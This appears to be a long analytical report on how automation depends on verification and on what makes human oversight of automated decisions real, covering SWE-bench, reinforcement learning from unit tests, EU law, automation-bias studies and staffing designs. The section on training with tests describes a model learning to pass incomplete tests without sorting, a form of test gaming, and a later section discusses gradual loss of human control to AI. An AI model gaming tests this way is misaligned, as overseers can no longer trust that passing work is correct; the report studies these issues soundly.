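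Post-editing, or correcting a machine's draft, is a different job from translating. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) describes translators who used to be responsible for whole texts and now repair snippets without their context. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that this work pays poorly, but that excellent translators are still in demand at the expensive end of the market. Post-editing also creates new training data, because every correction pairs a machine's mistake with a human fix. Interpreters, who work with speech, are under pressure too. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that employees of one large American company complain of heavier workloads and erratic schedules.

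### Records that programmers kept for themselves

Programmers keep three kinds of record that turned out to be very useful for training AI. A version history stores every change to a program, usually with a note on its purpose, so that engineers can undo mistakes and combine their work. An issue tracker lists faults and requests. A unit test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result, so that engineers notice when a change to one part breaks another.

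Regulators did not require tests and records for most of the public code that AI companies could learn from, though they do for some software, such as aircraft controls. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and try to improve, needed the records because their maintainers accept changes from people they have never met. Porter thought that distrust between strangers drove professions towards explicit rules, and it seems to have had the same effect on open-source projects without any government involvement.

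SWE-bench, a set of problems for measuring AI coding ability, reuses all this directly. It gives a model a real fault report from an open-source project's issue tracker, together with the code from the version history as it stood before anyone fixed the fault. The model writes a change, and a computer marks it by running the project's own tests. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that accuracy on SWE-bench rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent in a year.

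### How a test trains a model

A test can also teach. Developers use reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries something, receives a score and changes accordingly. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer asks the model for a function that returns the median, or middle value, of a list of numbers. A test checks, for example, that the list 3, 4, 9 gives 4.
2. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
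3. A computer runs each attempt and scores it 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose three pass.
4. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.375, from each result. The passing attempts get +0.625 and the others −0.375.
5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the attempts with positive results more likely and the rest less likely. It then repeats the process with other tasks.

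If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, every result in step 4 is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. If only some pass, the model improves without anyone writing a correct solution or reading the attempts. Most unit tests can run in seconds, whereas a breast-screening programme may wait two years to learn whether a reader missed a cancer.

The model learns to pass the tests, which isn't always the same as doing the job. For example, if every list in the tests is already in order, a function meant to find the median can pass by returning the middle number without sorting. Given 3, 9, 4, that function returns 9 instead of 4. Because it passes the tests, training makes this mistake more common.

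In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, published in July 2025, the AI researcher Jason Wei stated the general idea as a "verifier's law", under which how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can verify the result. Wei lists five conditions that make training easier. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. He adds that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance, for instance by writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. An overseer who demands a reliable check on results may do that work for developers.

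"Proportional" is a figure of speech here, since Wei doesn't measure either quantity. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But Wei also says benchmarks rarely become popular unless their answers are easy to check, so results on the popular ones are weak evidence about progress on other tasks.

Translation fits the law badly. Brown and colleagues thought the choice among acceptable translations was largely a matter of taste. Koehn scored systems with BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human's, so a good translation in different words scores lower. English-to-Greek translation scored 27.2 and Greek-to-English 23.2, but translating from English to Greek and back scored 56.5, because the result was compared with the original English sentence. Machine translation still became good by learning from millions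 of examples. At least in some work, plentiful examples can apparently make up for a poor way of checking results.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which cites an amended version of Anthropic's stock-market filing. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. People can't be writing most of that code, though 45 times as much code does not mean 45 times as much useful software.

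Claude has taken over less of the company's research. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that it could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The difference between 90 and 26 per cent is what one would expect if automation starts with the work that is easiest to check. But research may also just be harder, and the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

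Anthropic's experience is weak evidence about other employers because the company has early access to its own models, a staff of specialists, and a strong incentive to show customers that Claude can code.

### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu, the three economists behind *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory on the difference between doing work and checking it. They argue that firms will automate measurable work first, whether it is simple or sophisticated, and that human checking will then become the scarce resource. Their cost of automating a task is

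c_A = H ÷ [K_C × (A + K_IP)].

H stands for the task's complexity, roughly how many subtle things someone has to measure to do it well. K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private knowledge, such as a firm's archive of expert decisions. Their cost of verifying the result is

c_H = w × t ÷ S.

Here w is the value of the expert's time, t is how long an error takes to become apparent, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A firm automates if c_A is lower than the cost of human labour, and it can afford checking if c_H is within its checking budget.

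Suppose two tasks each cost $80 to automate and $50 to do by hand, and the firm will spend up to $30 on checking either. Fixing a function that has good tests costs $1 to check, while choosing a design whose flaws will appear in two years costs $400 to check. If computing power quadruples, automating either task costs only $20, but checking costs the same as before. Both tasks are now cheaper to automate than to do by hand, but the firm can afford to check only the function fix.

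Catalini and colleagues divide all work in this way. The examples below are invented:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": fixing a well-tested function | "Runaway risk zone": choosing a design with slow-appearing flaws |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": mending a leaking roof | "Pure tacit zone": calming a family quarrel |

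The paper's main concern is the runaway risk zone, where a firm may save money by using unchecked work while others bear the losses. Hiring better experts might not help much. If an expert has twice the experience but costs three times as much, checking becomes 50 per cent more expensive.

In the first formula, a published archive of oversight records adds to A, while one that a firm keeps to itself adds to K_IP, as does a translation memory. Catalini and colleagues use the term "codifier's curse" for the way experts help to train their replacements by writing down what they know. A duty to follow up results could also reduce t by revealing errors sooner, which would make the work cheaper to verify and to automate.

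The theory's definition of verification is a weakness. Catalini and colleagues count a check as execution once it becomes measurable, as a unit test is. Verification then covers only the checks that aren't measurable, so it is partly true by definition that people must do them. It is unclear how large that remainder is and whether it shrinks as tools improve. Nobody can look up a task's H or an expert's S, so the two curves are hard to test against real firms. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs, and argue that firms are automating the junior work through which future checkers would gain experience. The decline fits their theory, but it doesn't show that checking has become the bottleneck.

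Another uncertainty is how far AI can check AI. The economist Tom Cunningham predicts in *LLM verification* (2025) that AI will do a great deal of this checking, and that documents will come with a checklist showing that several language models have confirmed their facts and logic, much as programmers already rely on unit tests. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut and warn that models with similar training may share blind spots. If three models each miss 10 per cent of errors, only 0.1 per cent get past all three when their misses are independent, but 10 per cent do when they all miss the same errors.

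### What language models change

Language models make written rules less valuable to developers. The Montreal team needed a grammar, and IBM needed millions of matched sentences. Yamada notes that today's language models learn mainly from ordinary, unmatched text, and that fairly small amounts of matched text can still improve their translations. But a language model makes an existing manual easier to use, since it can follow plain-English instructions that a programmer once had to turn into code.

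Checks on results have kept their value better, because developers still have to find out whether a model gives the right answers. Koehn set aside the European Parliament's proceedings from the last quarter of 2000 so that researchers could test their systems on sentences that were not in the training data.

Access to text matters as much as it did when the tape reached IBM. The European Parliament's website let anyone copy its proceedings if they named the source, but agencies kept their translation memories private. Copyright law now affects who may train models on which texts. According to Yamada, Japan permits most such training, while the European Union lets copyright holders opt out of commercial use.

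This makes it plausible that firms with well-documented processes adopt AI agents faster, but the adoption figures above can't establish it. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular AI products produced output people could check within seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. That pattern points to quick checking more than to good documentation, and early models may also just have been best at those tasks. A better test would compare firms of similar size in the same business, using a measure of how well each had documented its work before agents became available. Otherwise, firms that tidied up their procedures because they were about to buy AI would make documentation look like the cause of adoption.

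## What keeps human control of a legible process real

If ten people review 10,000 automated decisions a day, they have about 25 seconds for each one. Under European law, such reviewers should be competent and able to overrule the machine, but there is no minimum time per case. In experiments, skilled reviewers accepted many of a machine's mistakes, and a study of colonoscopies suggests that doctors may do worse on their own after working with AI.

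### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs authority, time, information and skill to change outcomes. The Massachusetts welfare worker who knew that a worksheet overstated a mother's income didn't feel free to depart from it. The Cigna doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal they signed, which is too little time to review a claim. Staff who let a tool find the evidence in a veteran's claim may not know what evidence the tool missed.

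Formal authority to overrule software doesn't give people real control if using it is risky. UnitedHealth staff reportedly risked discipline if they strayed too far from the software's estimate of a patient's stay. Incentives can also encourage corrections in only one direction. In food assistance, only wrong approvals add to a state's bill, so a cautious reviewer will check approvals more closely than denials.

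In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) distinguishes people who can influence a decision as it is made from people who can only correct it later. A radiologist who reads a scan with AI support can change the result before the patient hears it, and mostly needs to judge the scan independently. An auditor who reviews last month's system logs needs good records and the power to reopen cases.

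### Minutes per case

Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day at five minutes each would take about 833 hours, or about 119 reviewers each spending seven hours a day on cases. Ten reviewers would have only 70 hours a day, or 25 seconds per case. Someone who reads 240 words a minute could read 100 words in that time but would have no time left to think about the decision.

Ten reviewers could instead spend five minutes on each of 840 cases and leave the other 9,160 unreviewed. The organization could no longer claim that a person reviews every decision, but the same staff might accomplish more.

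Reviewers also make mistakes of their own. Let p be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

p × d > (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that reviewers wrongly overturn 1 per cent of right decisions however long they take. They correct 20 per cent of the machine's mistakes in 25 seconds and 70 per cent in five minutes. With these invented rates, the daily results for 10,000 decisions would be:

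| Machine's errors | Time per case | Errors corrected | Right decisions overturned | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 seconds | 80 | 96 | 16 more errors |
| 400 | 5 minutes | 280 | 96 | 184 fewer errors |
| 100 | 5 minutes | 70 | 99 | 29 more errors |

If the machine improves from 400 errors a day to 100 and the reviewers stay the same, careful review goes from helping to doing slight harm. Reviewers therefore have to be better to improve on a good machine than on a poor one. But the formula counts all errors equally. Losing a disability benefit is much worse than getting a small overpayment, so reviewers who mainly catch serious mistakes could be worth having even if they add some minor ones.

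### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organization may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

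The word "solely" makes the rule easy to evade. If an employee clicks "refuse" whenever the software recommends it, the organization can still say that a person decided. European data protection authorities have responded with guidance that the person's involvement must be meaningful and more than a token gesture.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in December 2023 with its ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

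The court held that a "decision" can include a calculated probability if it significantly affects someone. SCHUFA had calculated the credit score in this case automatically, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Calculating the score was therefore itself an automated decision, as long as lenders relied heavily on it.

The court also saw that a borrower could otherwise learn very little. The bank that refused the loan generally didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, denied making a decision. A loan officer who didn't know how the score was reached would also find it hard to overrule, except by guessing.

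This is a better test than checking whether a person took part, because it depends on what usually happens after the machine produces its output. But the ruling concerned a score that one organization passes to another, so it doesn't settle how closely employees may follow their own employer's software. Such scores also remain lawful if they fall under one of the exceptions and come with the required safeguards.

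Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amending it as part of a package to simplify digital law, but a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position. A day later, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come.

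### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems even if they only advise, so an organization can't avoid it by having a person make the final decision. Developers must design these systems so people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. Laux lists these requirements from the original proposal, and the law adopted in 2024 kept them.

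As written, this covers authority, information and skill fairly well. It leaves out time, unless that counts as part of the "necessary support" that organizations must give their overseers. Laux adds that the proposal didn't specify what qualifications overseers need and gave little guidance on making oversight effective. Technical standards may eventually fill some of these gaps.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these dates:

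| Kind of system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems in use before the date the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private bank that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years by making only minor changes to the design.

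### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require.

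People overseeing a machine sometimes trust it too much. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. People also sometimes make things worse by overriding the machine. American judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining a recommendation didn't reliably help, and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

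Green also argues that human oversight policies protect bad systems from criticism. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had said it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to choose the standard report category for 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggestion supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust them. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

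| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using real AI software found more cancers than those working without it. People can follow some of a machine's mistakes and still do better overall.

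A 2025 trial suggests that training doesn't remove automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias therefore looks like weak protection.

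Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever was better alone. More hopefully, the combination did better where people on their own had outperformed the AI. That suggests using reviewers where they have knowledge the machine lacks. It may also explain an exception that Green mentions, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The staff may have had knowledge of the families that the algorithm lacked.

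### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Reviewers may also lose skill if the machine usually does the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

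The fall is worrying, but other changes could explain part of it. The centres also carried out 734 examinations with AI in the later period, for a total of 1,382, so the doctors may have been much busier. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had previously achieved without it, which suggests the patients or working conditions had changed too. If doctors did get worse within three months, they may have become less watchful without forgetting how to recognize an adenoma. Hospitals have good reason to measure their doctors' unaided performance, but this study can't show how quickly it declines.

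### What legible procedure protects

People with little power often need written procedures most. If a caseworker refused a mother aid because of a suspicion about her private life, the mother had little to argue against. If the refusal was based on a written income limit, she could show that the caseworker had added up her wages wrongly.

Written procedure also helps people who supervise experts. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* explains that judges and legislators ask for records, reasons and disclosure because they can't redo an agency's scientific work. It distinguishes Scott's legibility, which lets officials understand society, from "scrutability", which lets society understand officials. Robodebt had far too little scrutability, and a clear explanation of averaging would have made the mistake much easier to challenge.

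Procedure has drawbacks. The article's example is a revision of an American air-pollution standard that took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble to change one number. Engstrom (2024) adds in *The Automated State* that new procedures can make a cautious government even more cautious, and that rich and well-organized groups often use them more than others do. Even so, people are worse off with an official who can refuse them without giving a reason than with one who has to fill in too many forms.

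### AI as an extra overseer

Nobody reviews most official decisions after they are made. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that AI could help courts, legislators and the public search large records cheaply and test the assumptions behind a decision, instead of just confirming that a paper trail exists. Federal agencies had already reported 3,611 uses of AI, including 445 that they classed as high-impact, and overseers who work only by hand will struggle to keep up. The article proposes keeping a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and having courts defer to agencies that audit their AI against set standards.

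The argument is strongest where the alternative is no review at all. Ten reviewers can examine 840 cases a day out of 10,000, and software that chose those cases would only have to do better than chance. The District of Columbia's 1977 formula did better than chance at finding large welfare overpayments but not underpayments, which nobody had designed it to find. An agency that loses money on wrong approvals but not on wrong refusals will probably also look for the approvals. An outside body would have more reason to look for wrongful refusals.

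AI reviewers may share blind spots with the models they check, and a person still has to confirm what the reviewers flag, so human checking could remain the scarce resource.

### Human participation as a check

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't run without them, which gives people a kind of control that doesn't come from formal oversight. Wages account for about 60 per cent of American output, and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Firms have to attract workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose much of that influence even if they kept the vote. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits, for example, would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

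Competition could reduce human control of organizations even if nobody wanted that. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose out to firms that hand more decisions to AI. The successful firms could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion, making human control harder to restore. This scenario involves no sudden takeover, and they think it could happen even if AI systems did what their designers intended.

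The strongest version of this argument is that a reviewer's signature can't replace officials who have to carry out a policy, because those officials can object, delay, leak documents or resign. Robodebt had staff who objected and a whistle-blower, but managers carried on anyway, so participation is a weak check when the people involved have no authority. Still, a scheme that needed no staff would have had no internal objectors.

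Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that scenarios in which society loses control leave out conflict. They include many processes that reinforce the loss of control and none that resist it, so society slides towards catastrophe. In practice, people interpret events, organize, and sometimes force a change of course. Jedlička borrows an older metaphor in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

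The earlier cases partly support both sides. Courts and claimants eventually ended Robodebt, and pilots' unions are campaigning against single-pilot flights. But those unions couldn't save the flight engineer's job, and Robodebt lasted more than four years. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that opposition needs leverage, which people lose as organizations stop needing their work. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people resist early enough, which neither paper can settle.

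### The cost of control in staff

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed reviewers can really oversee it. The agency would have to publish this evidence and win public approval. Laux would build distrust of the reviewers into the system through limited terms, joint decisions, written reasons and court review. Both approaches still require choices about where to put people in the process.

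Suppose the agency with 10,000 decisions a day refuses 2,000 of them, and 12 per cent of the refused people appeal, which is about the rate in Medicare Advantage. A person needs 15 minutes to decide a case from scratch and an hour to decide an appeal. The other assumptions are in the table:

| Design | Cases a day | Minutes per case | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every decision | 10,000 | 5 | 119 |
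| People decide all refusals | 2,000 | 15 | 71 |
| Appeals | 240 | 60 | 34 |
| Staff for urgent cases if the machine stops | 500 | 15 | 18 |
| Blind human decisions on a 1 per cent sample | 100 | 15 | 4 |

The designs serve different purposes, so the one that needs the fewest people isn't automatically the best. An agency could combine the bottom three with 56 people, less than half the number it would need to review every item for five minutes.

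### Records without fixed criteria

An agency can require officials to record the facts, the outcome and their reasons without listing every permissible reason in advance. A supervisor can then question an unfair decision, and the official can still respond to something the rules didn't foresee. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) finds in a formal model that better records lower the risk of abuse, while more uniform approval criteria can raise it by showing a later government what will pass review.

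The main drawback of leaving room for judgement is inconsistency. American disability judges wrote reasons for their decisions, yet their approval rates differed enormously. Writing also takes time. Two minutes of notes on each of 10,000 decisions would occupy about 48 people for a seven-hour day. It therefore makes sense to fix the criteria for routine facts, such as age or income, and leave room for judgement where people's circumstances are hard to predict.

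Open criteria give little protection against automation, since AI can learn from the archive of decisions. The case for this design is that it preserves discretion now. The evidence that it limits abuse is still mostly theoretical.

### Reserved decisions and appeals

A law can reserve a decision to a person, as American law does for reading mammograms, and this reliably keeps someone in the process. Some laws reserve only the harmful outcome, such as a refusal that a clinician must sign, which takes less staff time because software can still approve easy cases. Neither kind of law guarantees real control, nor does the merit-staff rule in food assistance, because someone can meet these requirements in seconds. A rule that also specified what the person must read would be harder to satisfy with a signature alone. A minimum review time would help too, although staff might just leave the file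 open until the time was up.

Appeals direct human attention to cases where someone thinks the machine was wrong. They work only if the person hearing the appeal can consider new evidence and overturn the result. The agency may also need to suspend the decision during the appeal, because getting a benefit back does little for someone who has already lost their home.

Appeals are a limited check because few people make them. Green points out that they burden people whom a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Engstrom notes that correcting individual cases does little to fix a systemic fault, and the Australian tribunal's rulings against averaging did not stop Robodebt. Appeals would be more useful if each successful one obliged the agency to look for similar cases and publish what it found. That would add cases to review at first, but it could end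 a systematic mistake much sooner.

### Blind decisions and published override rates

In a blind sample, people decide a few randomly chosen cases without seeing the machine's answers, and the agency compares their decisions with the machine's. This addresses automation bias because reviewers can't follow a suggestion they haven't seen. Green cites experiments in which people and algorithms together did better when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's advice. Screening programmes already use a related method, in which two radiologists read the same scan independently.

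At 100 cases a day, the agency would have 2,000 comparisons after 20 working days. If people and the machine disagreed on 6 per cent of them, the agency could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of disagreement was between 5 and 7 per cent. A senior reviewer would have to study the six or so disagreements each day, since a disagreement isn't the same as an error. The sample would miss mistakes that people and the machine share. It would also be slow to reveal rare ones, since a mistake that affects one decision in 10,000 would turn up about once every 100 working days.

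Blind samples produce fresh human decisions on representative cases, which are very useful for training and testing a better machine. One of the best checks on automation could therefore also help to extend it. An agency could withhold the sample from the developers, but then they could not learn from the mistakes it reveals.

Institutions can easily publish how often reviewers overturn the machine's decisions, because the software can record it. But on its own, a rate of 0.5 per cent could mean either that the machine is excellent or that nobody is checking its decisions. Some regulators treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but a target for overrides would encourage reviewers to overturn good decisions.

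The override rate is much more informative alongside a blind sample. Suppose reviewers who can see the machine's answer override it in 0.5 per cent of cases, while people who can't see it disagree with it in 6 per cent. Most of the disagreement disappears when reviewers can see the answer. They may sometimes be right to defer to it, so the senior reviewer's verdicts on the disputed cases matter too. If the agency also published the median time per case, it would be harder to pass off 25-second reviews as careful ones.

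### Running the process without the machine

The power to switch off a system is of little use if nobody can do its work. If staff regularly handle some cases unaided, they keep practising, and managers can see whether their accuracy is falling. The blind sample provides some of this practice at no extra cost, especially if the agency rotates people through it. The colonoscopy study suggests that regular practice is prudent, but it doesn't show how much would be enough.

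Few agencies could afford to keep a full replacement staff. Making 10,000 decisions a day, at 15 minutes each, would take 357 people working seven hours. Handling only the most urgent 5 per cent would take 18 trained staff, who could do appeals or sampling the rest of the time. The agency would have to decide beforehand which cases counted as urgent, and test the arrangement by turning the machine off for a day.

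It would also need a rule for everyone else. One option is to approve every request, as the Ohio company in Medicare's AI trial planned to do at first. That protects patients and needs no trained reviewers, but the cost grows the longer the machine is off, and a benefits agency could hardly pay every new claim for months.
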